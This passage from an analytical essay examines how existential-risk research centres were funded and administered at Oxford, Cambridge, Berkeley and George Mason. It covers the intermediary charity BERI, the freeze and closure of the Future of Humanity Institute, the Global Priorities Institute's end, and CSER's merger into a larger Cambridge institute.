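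Open Philanthropy's published descriptions of its grants to the existential-risk centres mention no seats on appointment panels, although these are summaries, not the contracts. The Future of Humanity Institute's complaint was nearly the opposite of the one at George Mason. Oxford academics from outside the institute sat on its early appointment panels and made it harder to hire the people the institute and its donors wanted.

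Contracts also miss informal influence. George Mason University renamed its law school after the judge Antonin Scalia in connection with $10 million from the Koch Foundation and $20 million from an anonymous donor. In emails released in 2018, the law school's dean told the anonymous donor's representative that the faculty had voted unanimously to hire someone, and the representative answered "Great!" The faculty had already voted, so the email does not show that he affected the result, but it shows a closeness that no rule about committee seats would have prevented.

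According to The Christian Science Monitor's *George Mason faculty wants disclosure of Koch agreements*, George Mason's faculty senate wanted every gift agreement put in a public database within 30 days, with names removed for donors who wanted anonymity. It also wanted two professors on the committee that accepts gifts. Cambridge's rules require less disclosure than the senate wanted, because Cambridge must release the source and amount of a donation only if someone asks and no legal exemption applies.

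George Mason also reviewed hundreds of its agreements and found nothing "egregious". *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018), by the campaign group UnKoch My Campus, complained that the review had ignored centres like Mercatus. If that is right, the university left out the kind of unit where donors had been most closely involved.

### The outside charities

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) exists to do what a university's administration does slowly or not at all. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Berkeley centre, founded it in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020. It normally hires the people or buys the items researchers need, at no charge to them, instead of giving them money to spend.

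In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath, posting on a forum as sawyer (2022), wrote that BERI could, for example, hire a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, pay a contractor abroad, or buy from a supplier that the university does not use. *BERI is seeking new collaborators 2022* (2022) also lists food, equipment and an Uber account for travel. By 2022, the charity had provided more than $4 million of such help to groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and other universities. A similar notice from the pandemic, *BERI seeking new collaborators*, put the total at just over $1 million, so the service was growing fast.

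BERI also supported people who worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $500,000 over two years to cover stipends, software and computing for the centre's interns. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* describes an earlier grant of $705,000, which included a year's support for machine-learning researchers who worked with the centre as employees of BERI rather than of Berkeley.

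The two grants also show how using outside charities makes it harder to trace who paid for what. They add $1.2 million to the $17.7 million that Open Philanthropy awarded the centre through the university, but someone who searched only for grants to UC Berkeley would miss them.

Open Philanthropy sent much of its support for the Global Priorities Institute through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity that also housed several effective altruist organisations. Open Philanthropy could have paid Oxford directly, so Effective Ventures probably spent this money on the institute's behalf instead of passing it to the university. The Future of Humanity Institute planned a charity of its own, the Future of Humanity Foundation. Because the foundation would have served only one institute, it could have taken over far more of the institute's administration than BERI, which had fourteen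 university collaborations by early 2022.

Cambridge in America is also an outside charity, but it raises money for the university and its colleges, and American donors who give through it can claim US tax relief. Its trustees meet monthly to decide where the money goes, taking the donors' wishes into account. They then donate it to the university or a college, which applies its usual rules, so a post at Cambridge funded this way still has to go through Cambridge's appointment process.

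### What happens to $100,000

Suppose a funder has $100,000 for interns and computing at a university centre. The table compares the routes, using real overhead rates where they exist.

| Route | Left for interns and computing | University receives for overhead or fees |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to the university, overhead capped at 10% | $90,909 | $9,091 |
| Grant to the university, overhead at 59% | $62,893 | $37,107 |
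| Gift to Oxford, 2.5% levy | $97,500 | $2,500 |
| Charity spends it, other donors pay its running costs | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Charity spends it and adds 10% for its own costs | $90,909 | Nothing |

The first row applies Coefficient Giving's cap, so the sum for interns is $100,000 divided by 1.1. The second row uses the University of California's average negotiated rate. UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006) sets a fee on research gifts, so part of a gift to Berkeley would also go to the fee.

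The fourth row is possible only because someone else has paid the charity's staff. Open Philanthropy once gave BERI $100,000 for general support, which could cover staff costs. The 10% in the last row is an assumption, included because a charity without such support has to find another way to pay its administrators.

A funder with a 10% cap therefore saves at most $9,091 by using the charity, and perhaps nothing. That is a small return for setting up a second organisation, so avoiding overhead cannot explain much of Open Philanthropy's use of BERI. Open Philanthropy gave a more plausible reason when it described a $70,000 grant for the charity's 2024 intake, writing that BERI offers services "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

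When a charity spends the money, the university receives no overhead for the interns, though they may still use its desks and its professors' time. Cambridge can lose more, because a donation for a specific research project counts in the national assessment of research and may attract public money towards overhead.

### Relief from slow administration, or avoidance of checks?

The best evidence that BERI solved real problems is its own January 2022 survey of 58 people from its university collaborations, 28 of whom replied anonymously. On average, respondents thought 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not otherwise have happened, and another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or with more effort. One wrote of processes that are "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible".

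These figures are probably too high. BERI mostly surveyed people it had helped recently, half of them did not answer, and anyone who gets a free service has a reason to praise it. The average also gives someone with one project the same weight as someone with twenty. But even if the true share of rescued projects were half as large, it would still be large for a charity whose typical job was to hire a web developer or pay for software.

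Bernath thought it unlikely that existential-risk researchers simply make stranger requests than other academics. If he is right, a malaria researcher who needs a foreign contractor faces the same obstacles. The existential-risk groups were unusual in having donors who would pay for a way around those obstacles.

One argument for calling this arrangement avoidance is that it bypasses university checks. When BERI employs a researcher, no university panel has to approve the appointment, and the university doesn't review the donor because it never receives the money. Oxford's guidelines require senior officials to know who is behind an intermediary that negotiates funding for the university, but that rule would not obviously cover a charity that pays a contractor itself. California forbids staff to mislabel money to escape overhead or gift fees, but nobody has mislabelled the money here, since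 it belongs to the charity throughout.

BERI also did little to separate the researchers from their donors. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. Both donors also funded the centres directly. The George Mason agreements were released because a public university had to answer a legal request for them. Private charities have no such general duty, so BERI publishes information about its work by choice.

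How serious this is depends on what the charity buys. BERI compromises no academic principle by paying for software or lunch, and a university that needs weeks to approve either is wasting its researchers' time. Hiring researchers is different, because an appointment panel is supposed to test whether a candidate meets the university's standards, and outsiders who meet a researcher at a Berkeley centre will probably assume that the university has applied that test. The critics have a fair point about those posts, even if everyone BERI hired was excellent.

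The political scientist Allan Dafoe set up the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2017 as a programme of the Future of Humanity Institute, and it became the institute's largest team. In 2021, while the Faculty of Philosophy's freeze on the institute's hiring and fundraising was in force, the team left Oxford entirely and became an independent organisation. Sandberg, giving the institute's side, writes that it left to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions and then had great success.

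A group that uses BERI keeps its university affiliation while some of its work happens outside the university's control. The governance centre gave up both Oxford's employment and its administration, so it could no longer rely on university membership for credibility. In that respect its departure was more straightforward than using BERI while staying at a university, and the charge of avoidance against it is weaker. It did, however, leave with four years of work done under Oxford's name, which a new organisation would not have had.

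Researchers who leave a university also lose some protection from their donors. Under Oxford's rules, a donor gives up control of a gift once the university has it, and so cannot cancel a programme that the gift has already paid for. The Ellison Institute of Technology, which stands beside Oxford University but belongs to the Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, lacks that protection. *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell based on accounts from more than a dozen people involved, reports that Ellison tightened his control and cut several programmes, including work on pandemic preparedness. An independent charity with its own trustees and several donors is much safer than an institute with one owner, but it is not covered by Oxford's rules.

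## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Oxford has never explained in detail why it closed the Future of Humanity Institute. The most likely reason is that the institute had outgrown the Faculty of Philosophy, which had too few administrators to run it and little reason to want to after the institute's leaders had neglected the relationship for years. The Faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020. Outsiders often connect the closure with two scandals that happened about two years later, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the publication of a racist email that Nick Bostrom had written in 1996.

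Nearly all the testimony comes from people who worked at the institute. The fullest account is journalist Tom Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter that extends his article for Asterisk. Ough interviewed many former staff, but Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short prepared statement. Former staff are much better witnesses to what the Faculty stopped them from doing than to its motives.

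### From three years to forty staff

In the institute's first three years, money was short and its few researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarship. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. As the institute became better known, Bostrom tried to free his researchers from ordinary academic duties. They did not teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the traditional way.

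Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty. Ough quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the institute from 2011 to 2015 before running the Cambridge centre, as writing that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator once a month to go through the institute's plans. Nearly all of them were possible, though sometimes the institute had to follow a process it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Ignoring these steps had made a lot of extra work for the administrator. After the meetings began, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help the institute meet deadlines, and he once spent Easter Monday sorting out a visa problem for a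 researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

The story suggests that Oxford's rules did not make conflict inevitable. But it dates from when the institute was small, and Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thinks relations probably became too bad later for monthly meetings to repair.

The institute then grew quickly with Open Philanthropy's money. At its peak it had about 40 staff and was, by Ough's account, larger than the Faculty that housed it. Most of its staff were not philosophers, and its doctoral scholars came from subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. As far as Sandberg knows, its work with the reinsurer Amlin was Oxford philosophy's first collaboration with industry. A philosophy faculty's administrators would have had little experience with any of this.

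In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints, Bostrom called Oxford a "big creaky wheel" but praised its inefficiency for leaving "spaces and hiding places" where odd projects could grow. The institute became much more conspicuous that year, when Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million, the largest donation the Faculty had ever had. In a farewell essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef full of nooks for colourful fish, and the institute to a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and must either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours.

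Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened when Timpson became chair in 2018. They may be right, but the same year also brought the £13.3 million award, the Research Scholars Programme and the institute's doctoral scholarships, so any chair would have faced much more administrative work than the previous one. We can't tell from the timing whether the new chair or the new workload did more harm.

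In 2019, some of the staff listed possible threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. Many wrote some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze.

### The freeze

A freeze imposed in late 2020 stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money or recruiting staff and research scholars, though the institute sometimes negotiated exceptions. Sandberg and the institute's closing statement both attribute the decision to the Faculty, while Ough attributes it to the university. Every former employee who spoke to Asterisk believed that this and other restrictions were meant to throttle the institute's work.

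Whatever the motive, the hiring freeze hurt the institute more than it would have hurt an ordinary department. Because the institute extended only about 30% of its short contracts, a staff of 40 that could not recruit would shrink to about 12 within three years, even if nobody resigned. The real decline was probably faster, because the AI governance team left in 2021 and others resigned. By June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg concedes that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

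The institute's staff needed 308 emails to collect one small, already approved grant, which shows why they were so frustrated. At three minutes an email, that is more than 15 hours of work, or about two working days. Some of that time must have come from administrators in the Faculty or elsewhere in the university, so the episode also suggests why the Faculty might have found the institute a burden to host.

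The second episode had higher stakes. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led a forecasting project that, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day and supplied analysis to officials from several governments. Kulveit wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that he began to worry about other risks the institute studied, because a crisis could move much faster than a university could process a grant.

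If the aim was to warn of a second wave, the offer probably came in mid-2020, before the freeze. Oxford's ordinary procedures were therefore enough to stop the project without any special measures against the institute. Former staff believe that such delays led to deaths. That is possible, but governments would have had to act on the forecasts, and they already had other forecasters.

The Faculty, for its part, reproved staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly bill. Asterisk presents this as typical of the small things that annoyed the university. The travel complaint is more serious than it sounds, because the university would have had to answer for an employee hurt on an unassessed trip. None of these offences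 seems grave enough to justify closing an institute, but they would have made administrators less willing to do it favours.

### Going over the Faculty's head

The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Former staff told Ough that the approach was poorly received. Ough places it between the start of the freeze and August 2021. He does not report what Open Philanthropy said, or whether it mentioned future grants.

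The staff wanted the institute's largest donor to ask Oxford to change how it ran the institute. This was risky, even if everyone was polite, because Oxford's rules bar donors from influencing its decisions. The staff presumably thought they were asking a friend for help against obstruction, but a vice-chancellor could easily have seen a research group using its donor to get around its own Faculty. The Faculty had even more reason to see it that way.

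The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He explained why in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of the institute's allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and prioritised his own research over relations with the university. He thought this had harmed the institute. Someone else then passed the letter to the Faculty.

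Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter is unusually good evidence because Cotton-Barratt admired the institute, wanted it to improve, and wrote almost three years before the closure, when nobody yet had to explain it. His complaint about neglect also matches what Ó hÉigeartaigh remembers from years earlier.

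The institute's senior staff considered several ways out:

- Bostrom could continue to direct the research while a chief executive took over the management.
- One of Oxford's colleges could take the institute in.
- The Faculty of Physics could become its host, an idea that got as far as discussions.
- The institute could leave the university, as the AI governance team had done.

The Future of Humanity Institute neither left Oxford nor moved to Physics. Staff valued the connection with Oxford and were reluctant to leave, so they stayed under the Faculty of Philosophy, which would not let them hire. They also suspected the Faculty of sabotaging the move to Physics, though Ough reports only the suspicion. The move could easily have failed without sabotage, since Physics would have taken on a demanding group with few physicists.

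Meanwhile, the institute was losing the ability to run itself. In 2021 it moved to Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. Tanya Singh, who ran much of its administration and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. The Faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. That year the institute also found it could no longer update its own website. Bostrom later told Asterisk that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when he saw new rules and procedures piling up.

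### The 1996 email

In 1996 Bostrom was 23 and belonged to an email list of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. In a discussion about offensive ways of speaking, he wrote that black people are "more stupid" than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He also used a racial slur to show how he thought most people would hear the sentence. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

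Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, later found the email. Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish it, and on 9 January 2023 he released it himself with a new apology. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care can produce differences in cognitive capacity, and that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some of the institute's staff also disapproved of the apology, and one alumnus called it "insensitive".

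The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute. When staff asked about the institute's future, the university reportedly refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director, Bostrom. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

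The institute, which already could not hire, had therefore spent months without anyone who could negotiate for it. This is the most plausible way the email hastened the closure, and it would have had this effect even if nobody at Oxford held the email against the institute.

### The end, and what Oxford said about it

In late 2023, a few months after clearing Bostrom, the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. The institute closed on 16 April. Bostrom told Ough that the news was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

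Oxford gave no reason for the closure in its first public statement. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called it a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their important contribution. Oxford's later statement to Ough was only slightly more informative: "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research." It said that the university had decided to close the institute after such consideration, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work.

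Oxford did not explain why, if the trouble was structural, it closed the institute instead of moving it. It also did not mention the freeze or say whether the Faculty or the central university had made the decision.

Bostrom says Oxford gave him a more specific reason in private, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. When he asked whether the email had played any part, Oxford told him it had not. According to Ough, the university has not contradicted this account. The denial is still weak evidence, because Oxford had investigated Bostrom over the email and cleared him, and could hardly tell him afterwards that it was closing his institute for the same reason.

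### Which explanation fits the dates?

Former staff, Oxford and outside commentators have offered several explanations for the closure, most of which allow for more than one cause. The 2020 freeze is a useful test of these explanations, because its causes must have existed by then.

| Explanation | Who offers it | Earliest dated sign |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and rigid administration | Sandberg, Bostrom | 2011, when staff already blamed the Faculty's head of administration |
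| The institute's own uncooperativeness | Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cotton-Barratt | 2011, when Ó hÉigeartaigh found it ignoring procedures |
| Different ideas of good work | Niel Bowerman, assistant director | 2015–2017, when Bowerman worked there |
| Too little administrative capacity | Oxford, as Bostrom reports it | 2018, when the Faculty had to start spending the £13.3 million |
| Association with FTX | Raised in Cherwell's report | Autumn 2022 |
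| Bostrom's email | Outside commentators | January 2023 |

The collapse of FTX and the scandal over the email can't explain why the freeze began, because both came later. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent backer of effective altruism, and his fraud embarrassed people associated with the movement, but the freeze was about two years old when his company collapsed. The email dated from 1996 but became a public scandal only in 2023. Before then, a review had consulted someone about the institute's position within Oxford, and that person later wrote in the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* that relations were "already highly dysfunctional". Both scandals could still have made a rescue less likely, because a dean or head of college who might have taken in the institute in 2021 would have had much more to explain to colleagues in 2023.

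The remaining explanations all pass, so choosing among them depends on how well each accounts for what happened.

Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and the two episodes with grants show that the delays were real. But the Global Priorities Institute survived in the same Faculty and was still able to hire, so slow rules can't be the whole explanation. They would hurt an institute more if it constantly needed exceptions, as the Future of Humanity Institute did when it wanted to hire engineers, work with companies or move within weeks. Bostrom says that a philosophy faculty appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy and expects to replace that person 40 years later, whereas he wanted a research agenda that could change.

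Sandberg's closing history of the institute strongly supports the explanation that it was uncooperative. He admits that "we did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the Faculty, that the institute several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and that it "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure as it grew. Because Sandberg had every reason to defend the institute, these admissions deserve more weight than his complaints about the Faculty.

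The neglect was also partly deliberate. Sandberg lists a low regard for organisational politics, along with very few planning meetings and a tolerance for eccentrics, among the things that made the institute what it was. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic, told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and ignored signs that things were going wrong. She thinks his stubbornness suits a philosopher but not the head of an institute with political problems. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is more sympathetic, believes the same stubbornness protected the institute's intellectual independence, but wishes Bostrom had saved it for the things that mattered.

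Bowerman told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference helps to explain why the Faculty did not try harder to keep the institute. A department will put up with a troublesome unit that brings it teaching or admired publications, but the institute's researchers did not have to teach, and some of their best work may never have reached a journal. In the 2019 vote on threats to the institute, ten people endorsed the worry that too much research stayed in private documents, and no suggestion got more than fifteen votes.

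Donors widened this difference. When money was short, the institute had to produce work that other academics would accept. Open Philanthropy's grants, which funded the institute's best years, came with fewer such obligations, so they weakened its main incentive to be a good member of the Philosophy Faculty and to care about what its members admired.

The Faculty's opinion of the research is less clear. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it", but this is an outsider's impression. Cremer considers a good part of the research poor. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathised with Oxford, saying the institute had blurred the line between research and activism and citing its proposal for a national biosecurity institute. Another commenter replied that social scientists write policy proposals all the time, many of them more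 controversial. The reply is convincing about the biosecurity proposal, although philosophers may have less patience with policy work than social scientists do.

Limited capacity, the reason Oxford gave Bostrom, fits the freeze very well. The institute was at its largest just before the pandemic, and the Faculty already had too few administrators to spend much of the 2018 award. It may not have received much money to hire more. If the 10% cap on overhead that Coefficient Giving applies today was already in force, the university could have taken at most about £1.2 million of the £13.3 million for overhead, and the Faculty might have received only part of that. Having to recruit, pay and insure dozens of extra people on those terms would have given the university a good reason to impose the freeze.

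Limited administrative capacity explains the closure itself less well. Far fewer people worked at the institute by 2023, so it should have been easier to run. Oxford could answer that the institute no longer had enough administrators of its own and that the Faculty was having to lend it one. But the freeze had kept the institute from recruiting freely, so the Faculty had caused part of the shortage.

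Limited capacity also looks less persuasive as an explanation because, within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. A new lab may need far less administration than the institute did, so the two decisions are not strictly inconsistent. But they suggest that the Faculty had room for the subject and no longer wanted this particular institute.

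At a farewell gathering, the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, told colleagues that its closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. That probably overstates how inevitable it was. The institute had survived its first fifteen years despite the university's slow rules and its own bad manners. These became dangerous once it had 40 staff, most of them on contracts that would soon run out, and the university could stop it from replacing them.

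The best chance to avoid this was probably around 2018, when the institute knew that a lot of money and many new people were coming. Sandberg now advises similar groups to find "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders" inside their university. Ó hÉigeartaigh had done that job with one meeting a month, but by 2018 he had been gone for three years.

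## Why did the other centres fare differently?

The Cambridge and Berkeley centres were still running in 2026. Cambridge's had joined a larger institute and started a master's course, and Berkeley's consisted largely of professors whose jobs did not depend on it. The Global Priorities Institute had a much better relationship with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy than the Future of Humanity Institute did, but it closed too, at the end of July 2025. A good relationship with the host university seems to help a centre do its work without guaranteeing that it will last.

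### Three centres compared

The table compares the Global Priorities Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) on points that mattered in the Future of Humanity Institute's history.

| | Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | CSER, Cambridge | CHAI, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Faculty of Philosophy | Institute for Technology and Humanity, in the School of Arts and Humanities | Berkeley AI Research Lab |
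| Fit with the host's discipline | Close for philosophers, looser for economists and psychologists | Loose with the School, closer with the mixed institute | Close |
| Leader's university post | First an Oxford philosophy professor, then an economist on leave from Toronto | Since 2025, a political scientist with tenure at Helsinki | Holder of an endowed Berkeley chair |
| Teaching | Student fellowships and training for future economists | Master's course in global risk | Supervision of Berkeley doctoral students |
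| Funders | Open Philanthropy and others, shares unknown | Templeton World Charity Foundation, Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn | Mostly Open Philanthropy |
| Outcome | Closed July 2025 | Open in 2026 | Open in 2026 |

### Two institutes in one Faculty

The Global Priorities Institute is the most useful comparison because it shared a Faculty, offices and a major donor with the Future of Humanity Institute. A former Future of Humanity Institute employee, writing online about the freeze, recalled that the Global Priorities Institute kept recruiting long after the older institute had to stop. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant for the older institute's Research Scholars Programme in April 2021, but the programme still could not take on new scholars, so a lack of money does not explain the difference.

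Another participant in that discussion suggested that the Global Priorities Institute was hiring only because an allied charity, the Forethought Foundation, helped it bypass the Faculty. The former employee replied that, as far as they knew, most or all of the institute's staff worked for the university. If that is right, Oxford was giving contracts to one institute's recruits while refusing them to the other's. A general shortage of administrators can't fully explain this difference, but it could have contributed if one institute's requests were much easier to handle.

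The younger institute's work also looked more like philosophy. Niel Bowerman had described peer-reviewed papers as the Faculty's currency, and the institute produced a lot of them. The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists more than 40 philosophy papers by its staff that journals published or accepted in seven years. The institute's own staff earned most of their scholarly standing in philosophy, the host's discipline. The list looks equally strong in economics, but affiliates employed elsewhere wrote the papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*.

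The institute also did other work that a sceptic about longtermism could recognise as normal for a university. It held 20 workshops and ran lecture series named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson, both celebrated Oxford figures. It employed young economists before their doctorates and lists 14 later placements for them, at universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

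Hilary Greaves, the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, was an Oxford philosophy professor. But Nick Bostrom was also a professor at Oxford, and his Future of Humanity Institute still faced a freeze, so a director's rank alone didn't protect an institute.

### An unexplained closure

The institute announced its closure in one sentence of its written history, adding that interested researchers would continue many of its lines of work. It gave no reason, and Oxford does not appear to have given one publicly either. The best clues to the reason date from late 2024, about eight months before the institute closed.

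The economist Eva Vivalt succeeded Greaves around the beginning of 2023. She wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from the University of Toronto and would return each autumn to teach. She wanted the institute to do more empirical economics, build a larger network of economists at other universities, and do some work in psychology and on AI. By December 2024 she had resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, a philosopher at the institute, was to be acting director.

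Her departure became public in a discussion of new research agendas from the Global Priorities Institute (2024). A commenter asked how the institute could widen its scope when its budget seemed to be shrinking. Open Philanthropy's website listed grants of about $3 million roughly every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, and none in the year since. The commenter also had the impression that the institute had stopped hiring postdoctoral researchers.

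Vivalt conceded that "the funding environment is not as free as it was previously", but called the comment misleading. She said that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, that a grant could pay for activities many years ahead, and that the dates on Open Philanthropy's website did not match when the institute applied for money or received it. She also denied that the institute had skipped that year's student fellowship mainly to save money. She said the programme took up a lot of researchers' time and could run less often with little loss. The commenter withdrew the point about funding.

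Vivalt's version deserves more weight because she knew the accounts and the commenter did not. But she was worried about gossip and had good reason to reassure people as she left. She did not respond directly to the point about postdoctoral hiring.

The institute may also have made itself less necessary. Vivalt described its economics and psychology groups as "stubs", with most of the work they supported happening at other universities. She considered this a sign that the field had matured. A donor could instead see it as a reason to pay those outside researchers directly rather than keep an institute in Oxford, though no donor is on record as having reasoned this way. The release of three new agendas does not show that nobody was planning to close the institute, since Vivalt said they were mainly for outside researchers, who could use them whether or not it survived.

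The Faculty may also have wanted fewer institutes of this kind after its experience with the Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed 15 months earlier, though there is no direct evidence for this. The Faculty was willing to let the Global Priorities Institute hire in 2021, which suggests it was not hostile then, but this is weak evidence of its attitude in 2025.

Tighter funding and the lack of a permanent director together seem the most likely explanation, but this is little more than a guess. Vivalt's resignation alone cannot have been enough, because a university that wants to keep an institute can look for another director.

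### Professors on the Cambridge board

Bostrom had a lot of freedom in running his institute, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who left Oxford to run CSER, had much less. In an online discussion after the Oxford institute closed, he wrote that he had taken the Cambridge job somewhat reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement. He was far too junior to have Bostrom's authority, and Cambridge already had a board of senior professors. Most of them did not work on existential risk, and their views were quite different from his. The founder who agreed with him most, whom he did not name, stayed out of running the centre.

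By 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh could see how much this might limit his own plans, and he talked to Bostrom about resigning. Bostrom persuaded him that he would do more good by staying and guiding the centre as far as he could. In practice he carried out a plan that he and many others had shaped. He thinks that CSER and its sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, turned out quite differently from what he would have built, probably better in some ways and worse in others. He now believes that if he had wanted to realise his own vision, he should have become a professor first and then started something smaller.

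He wrote this in reply to someone who had attacked his record at Cambridge, so he had a reason to stress how little he controlled. He also said he could not speak entirely freely about the Cambridge centres. Still, his account fits his admission that Bostrom made some correct decisions that he himself would not have had the courage to stick with.

A board like this helps a university because professors from established subjects can vouch for a new centre to their colleagues and stop its manager from starting pointless fights. But they can make the centre more conventional than its researchers or donors want. Cambridge probably gained stability from the arrangement but lost some of the intellectual independence that Bostrom guarded at Oxford.

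### The merger and the master's course

In November 2023 Cambridge put CSER and the Leverhulme Centre into the new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers develop AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the institute is part of the School of Arts and Humanities, but its staff include computer scientists and robotics experts as well as historians and philosophers. CSER's researchers therefore did not have to fit a single discipline. Deborah Prentice, the vice-chancellor, welcomed the institute as proof that Cambridge was "rising to this challenge" of keeping technology within human control.

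The merger also gave the three centres a shared administration. In June 2026 the institute advertised for a permanent, full-time manager to lead its professional staff and oversee recruitment, budgets and grants. The manager would report to the School's deputy secretary, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026). An institute with three centres can more easily afford a proper administrative office, and the resignation of one administrator should do less damage there than it did at the Future of Humanity Institute.

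Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge* lists several degrees that the institute now offers. CSER's is a master's degree (MPhil) in Global Risk and Resilience. The Centre for Science and Policy's undated staff list includes Charlotte Hammer, an assistant professor in the same subject who specialises in health security. A degree brings in fees and needs teachers every year, so it gives Cambridge a reason to keep some of the staff when a research grant ends.

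It has not yet made the centre secure, as the funding of its directorship shows. Ó hÉigeartaigh was interim director until CSER (2023) announced the appointment of Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, who started that July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, the institute's support paid for a five-year director's post, and the centre could not have recruited Connelly without it. Even the centre's representative inside Cambridge therefore depended on an outside donor, which Tallinn had co-founded.

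Connelly left after about a year and a half to become a vice dean at Columbia. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered his successor only one year at first. The centre would use that time to argue for a permanent post, which depended on the success of the new master's course. The director was to lead its efforts "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University", so twelve years after its founding, the centre evidently still had to argue for its future. The advert gave no reason why a post with five years of funding had become a one-year appointment.

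S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, took over as director in March 2025. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* describes her as tenured at Helsinki and as a professor of international and global history, but the latter was Connelly's title at Columbia and is probably left over from his profile. She was still director in May 2026, when the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* carried her warning about a new nuclear arms race, so she has stayed beyond her first year. It is unclear whether the post is now permanent.

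The centre's finances in 2026 are also hard to judge. The institute spends about £6 million a year across all three centres, but CSER's share is unknown. The Future of Life Institute page that mentions Connelly lists a total of $1 million awarded to CSER. Adding this to the earlier records lowers the Templeton World Charity Foundation's share of recorded funding from 71–94% to 61–77%. CSER still had one main recorded funder, but depended on it less than the earlier figures suggest.

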